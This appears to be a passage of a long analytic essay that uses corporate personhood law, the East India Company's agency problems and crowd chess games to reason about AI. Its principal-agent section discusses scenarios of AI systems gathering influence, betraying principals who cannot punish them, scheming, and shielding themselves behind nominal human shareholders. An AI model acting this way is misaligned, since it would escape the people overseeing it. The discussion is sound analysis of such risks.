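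The Supreme Court adopted the aggregate theory in its first case on corporate rights, *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809). The Bank had refused to pay a Georgia tax on its Savannah branch, and a tax collector named Peter Deveaux had carried off two boxes of its silver. The Bank wanted to sue him in federal court because it expected Georgia's judges to favour the state. The Constitution opened federal courts to disputes between "citizens" of different states, and a bank is not a citizen. The Bank's lawyer, Horace Binney, argued that the real parties were its members, who were citizens, and Chief Justice John Marshall agreed. As Winkler points out, Marshall never said who the members were. If they included the shareholders, and even one lived in Georgia, the Bank should have lost, because the Court had already ruled that no one on one side of such a case could be from the same state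 as anyone on the other.

*Hale v. Henkel* (1906) is a good case for comparing the theories. A grand jury investigating the tobacco trade ordered Edwin Hale, an officer of one of the companies involved, to produce a large part of the company's papers. A sole trader could generally have refused to hand over papers that would incriminate him, and the case raised the question of whether a company could too.

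If the company is a creation of the state, the state may inspect its books to see whether the company has abused its powers, and Hale must produce them. If it is an aggregate of its members, an owner whom the papers would incriminate could object, just as a sole trader could, but a company whose shareholders were all innocent could not. If it is a real entity, the company itself is the suspect and could refuse even when the papers would incriminate no human being.

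The Court used the fiction theory to deny the company any privilege against self-incrimination. But in the same opinion it used something close to the aggregate theory, calling a corporation an association of individuals, and held that the Constitution protected it from unreasonable searches. It found the demand for papers far too broad.

The philosopher John Dewey complained in 1926 that people had used each of these theories to support opposite conclusions. Winkler's history supports his complaint. For most of American history, the opponents of corporations were the ones who insisted that corporations are people, though many critics of corporate power today blame that idea. Deveaux's lawyer, for example, argued that the Bank was a person distinct from its members and so could not claim their citizenship. Companies usually did better when judges ignored the corporation and considered the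 people behind it.

### Rights and duties, one at a time

No court or legislature ever decided in general what a corporation may do. The answer built up case by case, and the reasons varied.

*Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) gave corporations some protection against the governments that charter them. New Hampshire had tried to take control of the college by rewriting its charter, which the British king had granted in 1769. Marshall held that the charter was a contract and that the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts. Justice Joseph Story added that a state could avoid this result by reserving a right to amend when it granted a charter, and many states then did so. But when California relied on its reserved power in the San Mateo case, Field replied that it did not let the state take property a company had already acquired.

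The leading English case, *Salomon v. Salomon* (1897), concerned Aron Salomon, a boot maker who had turned his business into a company. The law required seven members, so his wife and five of his children took one share each and he took the other 20,001. When the company failed, its liquidator argued that it was Salomon under another name and that he should pay its debts. The House of Lords refused to make him pay. Parliament had set the steps for forming a company, Salomon had followed them, and the judges would not add a requirement that the other six members be independent of him.

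Corporations also acquired duties. *New York Central v. United States* (1909) overturned Blackstone's view that they cannot commit crimes. The railroad's employees had secretly given favoured sugar shippers discounts that Congress had forbidden. The company argued from the aggregate theory that a fine would punish its innocent shareholders, but this time the argument failed. The Court said that most business now went through corporations and that the law would have little effect if only their employees could be guilty. It counted the employees' acts and intentions as the company's own.

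Corporations gained rights of conscience and expression later than property rights. In the early twentieth century the Court said that corporations had property rights but not the rights that go with personal liberty. The more liberal Courts of the middle of the century were the first to grant them some of those rights. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Court ruled five to four that corporations may spend their own money to influence elections. The majority reasoned that the Constitution protects political speech whoever the speaker is, and that citizens do not lose this protection by associating in corporate form. The claimant was a non-profit group with a film attacking Hillary Clinton, but the Court has seldom distinguished between kinds of corporation, so businesses gained the same right.

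In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Court exempted a chain of craft shops with 23,000 employees, owned by a religious family, from a rule that large employers must include birth control in their health plans. The majority said that the purpose of treating companies as persons is to protect the people who own and run them. The exemption came from a statute, not the Constitution, so Congress could remove it by passing a law. *Citizens United*, a constitutional ruling, is much harder to undo. By 2016 sixteen states had endorsed a constitutional amendment to overturn it, but none has been adopted.

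American corporations have ended up with an odd mix of a person's rights and liabilities. They can own land, sue, be tried for crimes and pay for political advertisements, but they cannot vote or marry, and they still have no right to withhold evidence against themselves. Witt thinks the word "person" matters so little that we could call corporations bananas, as long as the law found some way to deal with the political power of their money.

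### What the history implies for AI

Whether an AI system should be a legal person is too coarse a question, because a legislature could grant some of the rights and duties of personhood without the others. It could let an AI system hold money, so that people it harmed could collect damages, without letting it sue anyone or pay for political advertisements. Scholars who argue over AI personhood often have different rights and duties in mind.

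Like Hobbes's bridge, a corporation can be a person in law without having a mind, and none of the cases above depended on whether it has experiences or beliefs. In *New York Central*, though, conviction required a guilty intention, and the court attributed to the railroad the intention of the employees who had arranged the discounts. Even a legal person with no members usually has someone to make decisions for it. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and the same law provided for two people to act on its behalf. If an AI system did the work of the railroad's sales staff, the court would have no employee's intention to attribute to the railroad. It would have to find an intention in the software, blame someone less directly involved, or do without one.

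The growth of corporate rights should worry anyone who hopes to grant AI systems a few rights and stop there. Those who drafted the Fourteenth Amendment did not plan the 312 cases. Winkler observes that corporations won their rights in court, without a popular movement or national consensus behind them. They had a commercial reason to keep suing, because a lawsuit may cost less than complying with a regulation, and even a lost case can discourage lawmakers from regulating again. They also used rights that other people had won. In the 1970s the consumer advocate Ralph Nader won a case for consumers that established a right to advertise, and tobacco companies then used that right against laws meant to help consumers. An AI system that could sue in its own name would have the same opportunities, and it might spend far less on lawyers.

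Every corporation that claimed rights had human members, and judges usually relied on that fact. Field protected the railroad's property because it ultimately belonged to shareholders. The justices gave similar reasons for the Bank in 1809 and for Hobby Lobby in 2014. An AI system has no members whose rights it could assert, so it could not use the corporations' most successful argument. It would have to rely on the fiction theory, under which it would have only the rights a legislature chose to grant, or on the real entity theory, which has succeeded in far fewer cases. The corporate record is therefore weaker evidence that AI systems will acquire rights than it first appears.

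An AI system is more likely to be protected through its developer's rights than by being treated as a person itself. If a state orders a developer to hand over every record of what its model has done, the developer, as a corporation, can object that the demand is an unreasonable search, as the company in *Hale* could. It can also use the rule from *Santa Clara* to challenge a tax on its data centres as unequal. The aggregate theory supports these rights because the developer's shareholders are human, and in practice they shield the AI system from outside inspection or control.

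*Salomon* suggests that this might take very few people. Six of the company's seven members were relatives who held one share each, and the judges declined to ask whether they had any real say. A company whose decisions were all made by software could presumably find six people willing to hold shares on the same terms. *Law Informs Code* describes a thought experiment in which each AI agent is placed inside a company with verified human shareholders. This arrangement would ensure that people owned the company, but not that they controlled it. The plans in Argentina and Delaware for companies run by AI raise the same problem, since a court may see no reason to check who controls a company if its paperwork is in order.

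## The East India Company and the control of a powerful agent

The English East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants who wanted to import spices. Two centuries later it ruled much of India and had an army that was at times twice the size of Britain's. Its directors struggled to control their employees on the other side of the world, and Parliament struggled to control the directors. Economists study such difficulties as principal-agent problems, and people who worry about AI disagree over whether this research should reassure them.

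### From trade to government

Elizabeth I's charter gave the Company a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade from the southern tip of Africa eastwards to the southern tip of South America. Other English merchants needed its permission to trade there. In Hobbes's terms, the Company was a body politic, a group whose limited powers the sovereign had set out in writing. Later sovereigns loosened the limits. Around 1670, Charles II allowed the Company to acquire territory, mint money, command troops, make war and peace, and hold trials in the places it controlled.

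The East India Company was at first a weak military power. In the 1680s it fought the Mughal Empire, which then ruled most of India, and lost. Its envoys had to prostrate themselves before the emperor, pay a large indemnity and promise to behave better. But the empire began to break up after 1707, and provinces such as Bengal became effectively independent.

In June 1757 Robert Clive, a Company officer, led about 3,000 men against the ruler of Bengal's army of some 50,000 at Plassey. Clive had already conspired with one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept his troops out of the battle and then became ruler. Mir Jafar and his successors depended on Company soldiers. In 1765, after another war, the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted the Company the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company could now use Bengali taxes to buy Bengali cloth and pay for more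 troops. At its peak it had about 260,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

The directors in London could not supervise any of this. *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, by the sociologists Emily Erikson and Peter Bearman (2006), puts the Company's operations in the East six to eight months from England by sea. News of Plassey can therefore hardly have reached the directors before the end of 1757, and anyone who wrote to Calcutta with a question waited at least a year for the answer.

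The Dutch chartered a similar company in 1602 and let it build forts, keep soldiers and make treaties. In 1619 it seized a port on Java, renamed it Batavia (now Jakarta) and governed its Asian possessions from there. Two years later it killed, enslaved or drove out nearly all the people of the Banda Islands to secure the supply of nutmeg. According to Ruef (2015), in *Review of Between Monopoly and Free Trade*, it started with nearly ten times as much capital as the English company. Its headquarters in Batavia was also much closer to its employees, but this mostly moved the problem of control to Batavia. Erikson and Bearman describe officials there who siphoned off profits and failed to pursue direct trade with China. The company collapsed at the end of the eighteenth century, and the Dutch state took over its territory and debts. The company also comes up in the 2026 dispute over Argentina's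 and Delaware's plans for companies run by AI.

### Famine and a state loan

Bengal's harvests failed in 1768 and 1769, and by the summer of 1770 people were starving to death across the province. The Company's council in Calcutta paid to distribute some rice, but it also bought rice for its army and raised taxes by 10 per cent to meet its revenue target. Some of its employees and their Indian agents created local grain monopolies.

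Officials at the time thought that about a third of the population, some ten million people, had died, and many historians have repeated the figure. Recent estimates are much lower. The historian Rajat Datta puts the toll at about 1.2 million. The demographer Tim Dyson finds ten million barely credible, because the Company had no population records for most of Bengal and many of the missing had moved elsewhere. Published estimates range from one to ten million, but few specialists now defend the top of that range.

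John Cartier, the second most senior member of the council, had warned the directors in September 1769. At the usual speed, his letter would have reached them in the spring of 1770, and no reply could have reached Calcutta before the autumn, when the worst months were over. The council's own information was poor too. In January Cartier proposed a small tax cut for the afflicted districts, but he withdrew the proposal ten days later because the revenue was still coming in. The accounts would not show whether a peasant had paid the tax out of a good harvest or by selling his plough.

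The Company was soon short of money as well. It had promised the British Treasury £400,000 a year and raised its dividend to 12.5 per cent, assuming that Bengal would keep paying. In 1772, with a credit crisis in London and warehouses full of unsold tea, it could not meet its debts and asked the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million with conditions the following year.

### How Parliament regained control

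| Act | What it changed | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Appointed a governor-general and council for Bengal, provided for a royal court in Calcutta, capped dividends until the Company repaid the loan, and made the directors show ministers their letters on war and revenue | Its monopoly, its army and the Indian revenues |
| 1784 | Created a Board of Control, through which ministers could read the Company's papers and give orders on government and war | Its trade and most appointments |
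| 1813 | Opened trade with India to other British merchants | The tea trade, the China trade and the government of its territories |
| 1833 | Ended the remaining monopoly and made the Company stop trading | The government of India, on the Crown's behalf |
| 1858 | Transferred the government and the armies to the Crown | Its legal existence and its shareholders' dividends |

The Company dissolved on 1 June 1874, under an act that bought out its shareholders. Parliament had already removed it from government, a century after Plassey and 85 years after Parliament first seriously tried to control it.

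Several of these acts worked badly. The act of 1773 gave the governor-general, Warren Hastings, a single vote in a council of five, and three hostile colleagues outvoted him for two years. The act of 1784 declared that conquest in India was against the wishes of the nation, but the Company went on to conquer most of the rest of India, often with the approval of the ministers who were supposed to restrain it. The act of 1858 followed a huge rebellion that started among the Company's Indian troops.

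Parliament had some strong means of controlling the East India Company. The Company's charter came up for renewal about every twenty years, and the Company sometimes needed to borrow. Its directors lived in Britain, and most of its senior officers wanted to retire there, so British courts could try them. But Parliament was reluctant to use these powers, because the Treasury had come to rely on the Company's payments and many members of Parliament owned its shares. The state rescued the Company when it ran out of money in 1772.

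Parliament's control of the Company did not mean that the Company served Indians. The act of 1833 made Indian taxpayers pay the shareholders' dividends, which suited both Parliament and the Company. An agent can become more obedient to its principal without treating anybody else better, which is the difficulty Eagleton raised about Runciman's "we".

### The captains and their private trade

The Company's directors had much the same trouble controlling their employees that Parliament had controlling the directors. The employees had their own interests, and nobody was watching them. The directors wanted each ship to collect its cargo and come straight home, but captains could make more money by using the Company's ships and crews to trade between Asian ports on their own account.

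The directors tried oaths and bonds. Edward Barlow, a first mate in 1682, had to swear not to trade in the Company's goods and to pledge hundreds of pounds as security. On how people had kept the oath, he wrote, "let their own consciences be the judge". The Company was not very candid with its own superiors either. Erikson and Bearman mention that it sometimes recorded a ship as 499 tons to avoid having to carry a chaplain, which was required on ships of more than 500 tons.

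To see what such an agent can gain, suppose the directors know whether a voyage succeeded but not how hard the captain worked. For the captain, working hard is as bad as losing 1 unit of money, but it raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. The directors offer him a bonus, *b*, if the voyage succeeds and nothing if it fails.

A captain who works hard can expect 0.8*b* − 1, and one who does not can expect 0.4*b*. He will therefore work only if

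0.8*b* − 1 ≥ 0.4*b*, which means that *b* ≥ 2.5.

The smallest bonus that gets the captain to work hard is 2.5, which makes his expected pay 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0. Subtracting 1 for his effort leaves a surplus of 1, which economists call an agency rent. He gets it because an idle captain would still succeed four times in ten and collect 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 on average, and the directors have to leave a hard-working captain at least as well off. If they could watch him, they could pay him just 1 for the work.

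The directors may also bear a loss that benefits no one. Suppose a successful voyage is worth only 4 to them. Hard work by the captain then adds 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 in value and costs 1, so it is worth doing. But the directors would have to pay 2.0 to get it, so they are better off paying no bonus and accepting an idle captain.

Hidden effort alone does not guarantee the agent a surplus. If the directors could charge the captain 1 for his command, he would still work, since the bonus is unchanged, but his surplus would disappear. Captains did buy their commands for most of the Company's history, but they bought them from the shipowners who leased vessels to the Company, so the directors did not get the money.

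*Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (Hejeebu 2005) argues that the Company controlled its employees by allowing them to trade privately and threatening to dismiss them, while salaries and bonds had little effect. The permission to trade was valuable, and an employee who lost his job lost it too. A principal can therefore benefit from letting an agent enjoy a surplus, because the agent then has a reason to keep the position.

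### How disobedience helped the firm

By 1680 the Company had given up its own trade between Asian ports and left it to individuals. Captains were allowed some cargo space for private goods but were not supposed to delay the voyage home. Many deliberately missed the sailing season to trade for another year. Erikson told Columbia Magazine that the Company dismissed and fined those it caught (*Scofflaw Skippers Tricked East India Co., Chart First Global Trade Routes*). The Company owed shipowners fees for late returns, which probably came to as much as 36 per cent of profits in some seasons.

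To learn how these captains affected the Company's trade as a whole, Erikson and Bearman reconstructed its routes from the records of 4,572 voyages. Captains did not record in their logs that they were breaking the rules, so Erikson and Bearman classed a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in the East longer than average and returned to a port by way of at least two others. Of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764, 288 met both criteria. The captains of these voyages also tended to know the region better, as one would expect of people who traded at their own risk.

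Erikson and Bearman then mapped the ports that the Company's ships connected and removed the private voyages. The map split in two for 1712, 1720 and 1728. It stayed better connected when they instead removed the same number of ordinary voyages to similar destinations. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to find new ports that later joined the network. Erikson and Bearman conclude that the captains, each pursuing his own profit, connected markets that had been largely separate, and so left the Company better informed about prices and less dependent on any one supplier.

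Some of this result follows from how private trade was defined. A voyage counted only if it was long and doubled back, and such voyages usually connect more ports than ones that go straight out and home. A company with a well-connected network is also not necessarily profitable. In a review of Erikson's later book on the subject, Ruef reports that the English company's share price and trade did much better than its Dutch rival's by the 1720s and 1730s. But he points out that Erikson had no comparable data on Dutch routes, which makes it hard to say how much of the difference came from disobedient captains.

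Nobody at the Company planned this benefit. The directors complained about late ships for a century and cracked down once they had the means. The captains' disobedience helped because their business happened to be close to the Company's, and both gained from more places to buy and sell. The Company employees who hoarded grain in 1770 were also trading on their own account, but their hoarding had no known wider benefit.

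### Does the theory apply to AI?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which people gradually lose control to AI systems. In his scenario, AI becomes very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as higher profits or fewer complaints to the police, and these goals drift away from what people want. Some systems also seek influence for its own sake, and these come to dominate because they are good at getting it.

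The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, objects that Christiano's argument conflicts with a large literature on principals and agents. He expects an agent's surplus to grow roughly in proportion to the value of its work. If AI systems do twice as much for people, they may keep twice as much for themselves, and people will still be better off. Hanson argues that for Christiano to be right, the agents' gains and the principals' losses would have to grow so fast that people ended up worse off than if they had never delegated anything.

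Hanson finds no support for this in the literature. Its models usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, which in a sense makes them infinitely smart, yet the models still tend to predict modest surpluses. He asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs ministers, and doubts that the child would be better off with stupid ones.

The example of the captain supports him, because in this model a more capable agent is cheaper to control. If the captain is so able that hard work costs him only 0.5, the bonus he needs falls to 1.25, his expected pay to 1.0 and his surplus to 0.5.

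Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, put Hanson's argument to Christiano, who replied that his scenario requires only ordinary surpluses, not unusually large ones. AI systems could save their earnings until they had more influence over the future than people did, and might then use that influence against people. The theory measures what agents extract from a job, but not what they do with it afterwards. For example, if an agent buys a gun with her wages and later shoots the principal, the shooting does not count as an agency rent.

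Carlier and Davidson also consider the older fear that a superintelligent system will do something disastrous that its designers never thought of. Nearly all the models rule this out by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the agent. To see why this matters, suppose the captain can make 3 by abandoning the voyage and trading for himself. If the directors know, they can raise the bonus to 5. He will then do the job, and if success is worth 10 to them, they will still make 4 on average. If they don't know, they will offer 2.5, and he will take their ship and leave them with nothing. The second case is no harder to calculate, but the directors can't learn from the calculation whether they are in it.

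They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent, even after asking several specialists. They consider this gap the most serious obstacle to applying the theory to AI. They also note that the results are sensitive to small changes in the assumptions, and that most models assume a court will enforce any contract the parties sign.

The last point is central to Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too if*. He argues that human agents betray their principals completely when they can get away with it, and that Hanson's case depends on institutions that can catch and punish AI systems. Carlier and Davidson rank the problem lower, partly because they expect people to stop using AI systems if agreements with those systems prove unenforceable.

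Hanson was not persuaded, and says in the comments under their review that anyone can dismiss an economic theory by pointing to its assumptions. He argues that ordinary principals often don't know what their agents might do, so if this caused disasters that the standard models missed, economists would have had good reason to build better ones. He thinks people who claim that AI is radically different should have to show it. That is a reasonable demand, but the literature contains almost no weak principals, so it can't show that they are safe.

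Others have continued to apply the theory to AI in more modest ways. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw on economic work about contracts that cannot cover every case. Hobbes had the same worry about letters patent. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists have already defined some of the behaviour that AI researchers call scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. Neither approach requires the surplus to be small.

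### One agent, two principals

The Company's history offers Hanson some support. The directors knew far less about Asian markets than their captains did, and could not contact them for months at a time. The captains took what they could, but the Company still grew rich. Parliament knew even less about India, yet it eventually regained control. A principal can evidently survive knowing much less than its agent, at least when both are human.

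The Company also had a principal in India, the emperor Shah Alam. When he gave it the right to collect taxes in 1765, it formally became his revenue officer. It promised him 2.6 million rupees a year in return but stopped paying within a decade. The emperor could not sue the Company or refuse to renew its charter, and his army was too weak to defeat it. He had not appointed it entirely freely either, since he made the grant after losing a war.

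Over the same years, the Company kept its surplus within some limits in its dealings with Parliament but took nearly everything from the emperor. This is what Armstrong's argument would predict, since Parliament could punish the Company and the emperor could not. The Company wasn't cleverer than Mughal officials in any way that would explain the difference. The case also counts against the idea that people will stop using an agent once they find they cannot enforce its promises. The emperor had no way to dismiss the Company, and Parliament chose to lend it money even though it could have dismissed it.

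The history also fits Christiano's concern about savings. The Company used Bengal's taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more territory to tax. It could grow this way without an enormous gain in any single year. Principal-agent theory would also leave out most of the harm, since the people who starved in 1770 were neither the Company's principals nor its agents. Carlier and Davidson warn about this problem when they call agency rents too narrow a measure of what could go wrong with AI.

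The history cannot show what happens when an agent is far more intelligent than its principal, which is the question they rank first. The Company had more soldiers than the emperor and knew more about India than Parliament did, but ordinary people made its decisions. It also acted slowly because its orders travelled by sailing ship, which gave Parliament time to respond. Parliament passed its first regulating act eight years after the revenue grant and took another eleven to repair the worst faults.

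## Kasparov against the World and the limits of group intelligence

The East India Company was far more powerful than any individual, but not obviously cleverer. Whether a firm is a kind of superintelligence depends partly on whether organising people can make them cleverer as well as more powerful. Writers who think it often doesn't like to cite a 1999 chess game in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played against internet users who chose their moves by vote.

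### The game

Kasparov played White and made his first move on 21 June. According to the host, Microsoft (1999), he moved every 48 hours, and the public team, known as the World, had 24 hours to vote on each reply. The World played whichever move got the most votes. Four teenage experts coached the team by publishing recommendations, which players argued about on an online forum. More than 58,000 people from over 75 countries voted. After four months and 62 moves, 51 per cent of the voters chose to resign.

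The voters varied widely in skill. On one move, 2.4 per cent of the votes were for illegal moves, according to the physicist Michael Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World*. The World nevertheless played well, largely because of one of its coaches, Irina Krush, the fifteen-year-old US women's champion. On move 10 she proposed a queen move that nobody had played before in a recorded game. She recalls in Krush and Regan's *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (1999) that she found it while looking at positions on an old pocket chess set. Kasparov called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess".

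Krush also kept a public tree of possible moves and replies, which she filled with the best ideas from the forum and from several grandmasters. From move 10 to move 50, the World played her recommendation every time.

The World made its decisive mistake on move 54, when only seven pieces were left. Krush recommended giving up a pawn, and the World voted to do it. Databases that solve such endings exactly later showed that this lost the game, and that the moves the other three coaches wanted would have held the draw.

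### What the result shows

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article from an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, cites the game to show that on some tasks a large organisation is not much better than a very able individual. Miles does the same in a 2018 video. Both say that a group playing a strategy game will do about as well as its best player.

The result alone can't establish this, because Kasparov was not on the World's team. It shows that 58,000 people failed to beat Kasparov, but they may still have played far better than any of them could have alone. Nielsen thinks they did, and he calls the game one of the strongest in history. Kasparov said he put more energy into it than into any other game of his career. He also read the World's forum during the game, so he knew what his opponents were planning.

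Some readers disagreed with Nielsen in the comments under his essay. One, a tournament player, pointed out that a champion loses much of his advantage at a move a day, because his opponents can consult opening books and try out moves on a real board. He thought that Krush and the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman had done most of the important work, while the weak voters split their votes among many bad moves. He would have bet on three lesser grandmasters analysing together to beat Kasparov at this pace. Kasparov also had help from other strong players and from chess programs.

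The website Chess.com has since hosted three more games of this kind. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand won his in only 24 moves (Green, *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game*). In 2025 the World drew with Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, after six and a half weeks of play (Michigan Public, 2025). Later that year it lost to Levy Rozman, an international master (the title below grandmaster) who makes popular chess videos.

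| Opponent | Year | Players for the World | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garry Kasparov | 1999 | over 58,000 | 62 | Kasparov won |
| Viswanathan Anand | 2024 | 68,969 | 24 | Anand won |
| Magnus Carlsen | 2025 | over 143,000 | 32 | Draw |
| Levy Rozman | 2025 | 225,054 | 41 | Rozman won |

The largest crowd lost to GothamChess, the weakest opponent. In TarjeiJS's *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*, one of the World's coaches complains that the team discussion could not stop the majority from capturing pieces whenever it could. The crowd that drew with Carlsen came within 700 votes of giving away a piece on move 5, but the same coach says in TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that its discussions later became more organised. The four games fit Nielsen's view that coordination matters more than numbers, but they can't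 prove much, especially as the Carlsen game used a variant of chess that shuffles the starting position.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

Arbital contrasts chess with aircraft design. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could design alone. It can divide the work into wings, engines and controls, give each part to specialists, and test whether the parts work together. SpaceX does the same with rockets. Choosing a chess move can't be divided in this way. One person can study the queen and another the bishops, but somebody still has to judge the whole position. Miles concludes that specialisation gives a firm superhumanly broad intelligence, but not superhumanly high intelligence.

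Arbital also gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010. The company could find its strongest player, but the rest of its staff would add little, and it would lose to the world champion. Miles uses StarCraft as his example, a computer strategy game he chose because people could still beat AI systems at it.

That example dated quickly, because in 2019 the AI company DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional StarCraft players and ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov at chess in 1997, two years before he beat the World. These results show that a single machine can surpass the best humans at tasks where adding more humans helps very little, but they don't undermine what Miles says about groups of people.

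The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together perform far better than any one of them. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, adds that a collective superintelligence can improve by gaining members or by organising them better. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, however many of them try.

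Firms come closest to collective superintelligence, according to AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI risk. They can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists probably wouldn't have discovered general relativity in Einstein's place. The physics example is a guess, since nobody can run the experiment, but it illustrates what firms are supposed to lack. Bostrom's definition, as the EA Forum gives it, also requires a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform "any current cognitive system". No existing firm could meet that standard, because existing firms are among the systems it would have to outperform.

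### A group that keeps its best idea

When a group cannot divide a task, it can still ask everyone for an idea and keep the best one. Miles built a simple model of this. The quality of each person's idea follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. If the ideas are independent and the group always recognises the best, its expected quality is

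100 + 20 × *m*(*n*),

where *m*(*n*) is the average size of the largest of *n* independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| People (*n*) | *m*(*n*) | Expected best idea | Figure in Miles's video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 111 | 107 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 131 | not given |
| 100 | 2.51 | 150 | about 125 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 165 | about 135 |

The figures from Miles's simulation are too low for the distribution he describes and would fit a standard deviation of between 10 and 12. His main conclusion still holds, because the corrected figures also show diminishing returns. Going from 10 people to 100 adds 19 points, and the next 900 people add only 15. He leaves viewers to work out the result for all seven billion people then alive, which is about 228.

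In this model, the best idea from a group of a thousand almost always scores above 150, a level that one person reaches about once in 160 attempts. But every idea the group chooses came from a single member.

The model is also generous to the group, because colleagues who trained at the same schools and read the same reports tend to have similar ideas. Suppose the quality of any two people's ideas has a correlation of 0.5. Half of the variance then comes from something everyone shares, which raises or lowers all the ideas together, so the group gains nothing from it by choosing among them. The part that differs from person to person has a standard deviation of 20 × √0.5, or about 14.1. For 100 people, the expected best idea falls from 150 to

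100 + 14.1 × 2.51 ≈ 135.

A poor judge lowers the value of the chosen idea by exactly the same amount. Suppose the ideas are independent again, but the person choosing among them misjudges each one by a random error that also has a standard deviation of 20. The apparent scores then have a standard deviation of 20 × √2, or about 28.3, so the best-looking of 100 ideas will appear to be 28.3 × 2.51 ≈ 71 points above average. Since the ideas and the errors vary equally, on average only half of that lead is real, and the chosen idea is again worth about 135.

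With both problems at once, 100 people reach only about 120, while five people with independent ideas and a perfect judge would reach 123.

Miles thinks the need for a judge limits what firms can do. In one game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move looked so odd that a commentator took it for a mistake, but it more or less won the game. If someone in a Go-playing company had suggested that move, the company would almost certainly have rejected it. The World also judged badly on move 54, although in that case strong human players had recommended the better moves.

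Engineers can sometimes test an idea they can't judge by inspection. A rocket company can build an engine and see whether it explodes, which is expensive but reliable. This may explain part of the difference between aircraft and chess, since a firm with a good test doesn't need a manager as clever as the idea's inventor. A firm deciding whether to enter a new market usually has no such test.

### How real groups perform

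Miles's model leaves out discussion, in which people can improve one another's ideas. In *DeliChess*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) studied discussion by giving small groups chess puzzles with five moves to choose from. The participants answered alone, discussed the puzzle in an online chat and then answered again. An answer scored 1 if it was the best move, 1/2 if it was the second best, 1/3 if the third best, and so on.

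The average score rose from 0.473 to 0.552, with scores improving in 157 of the 321 discussions and falling in 114. The groups were rather unreliable at recognising the best move when one of their members had already found it. In 52 discussions, a minority began with the best move and it became the group's most common answer. In 60 others, at least one person began with the best move but the group ended up favouring a different one.

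Discussion also occasionally led a group to a better move than any member's first answer. This happened in 19 of the 162 discussions in which nobody began with the best move, and Miles's model does not allow for it. But with only five moves to choose from, a group that gives up on a bad move may find a better one by luck, so the true number of discoveries is probably smaller.

Groups can also do well without discussion. *Crowd IQ* (Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues, 2012) combined British teenagers' answers to a 60-question IQ test by choosing the most common answer to each question. Small crowds of people with similar ability scored well above their cleverest member, although the gains levelled off as the crowds grew. Voting works here because people make different mistakes, but it works less well when one member is much better than the others, who can outvote her when she is right.

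Numerical estimates benefit even more from pooling. If 100 people make independent errors with a standard deviation of 20, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 2. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the average's error is about 14. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) notes that people's predictions become more alike when they can see one another's, which can make the crowd less accurate. But discussion can also improve accuracy. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) found that averaging the agreed answers of as few as four small groups was more accurate than averaging the separate answers of thousands of individuals.

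In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues claimed that groups have a general "collective intelligence", which predicts how well they do on many different tasks and depends only weakly on how clever their members are. If so, a firm might become much cleverer just by changing how its staff work together. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested the claim again in 2017 and found that members' IQ scores accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, which leaves much less that could be due to organisation. Both teams gave small groups fairly short tasks, so their results may not apply to a company with thousands of employees.

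### Forecasting and strategy in firms

Arbital claims that firms are generally no better at forecasting or strategy than their ablest members. A forecaster passes its test if nobody can predict which way the forecasts will be wrong. The share prices of large companies roughly pass, but Arbital thinks the companies themselves do not. When a company announces a foolish takeover and its share price falls at once, investors have seen a problem that its managers missed.

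The article makes an exception for the few firms with well-run internal prediction markets. In such a market, employees might bet on whether a product will be ready by June, and the price of the bet serves as a forecast. Arbital suggests that most firms avoid these markets because the results would embarrass overconfident managers. It says nobody knows of a comparable way to combine people's judgement about strategy. Firms are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their own chief executive.

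Arbital gives no data for these claims, and examples of foolish decisions by large companies are easy to find. Research on groups supports Arbital's claim about strategy better than its claim about forecasting. Pooled estimates are often very accurate, so a firm that collected its employees' forecasts properly might beat its best forecaster. If few firms do so, the obstacle is office politics rather than a limit on what groups can know. Strategy is more like chess, where somebody has to recognise a good plan before events have tested it.

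### Throughput and latency

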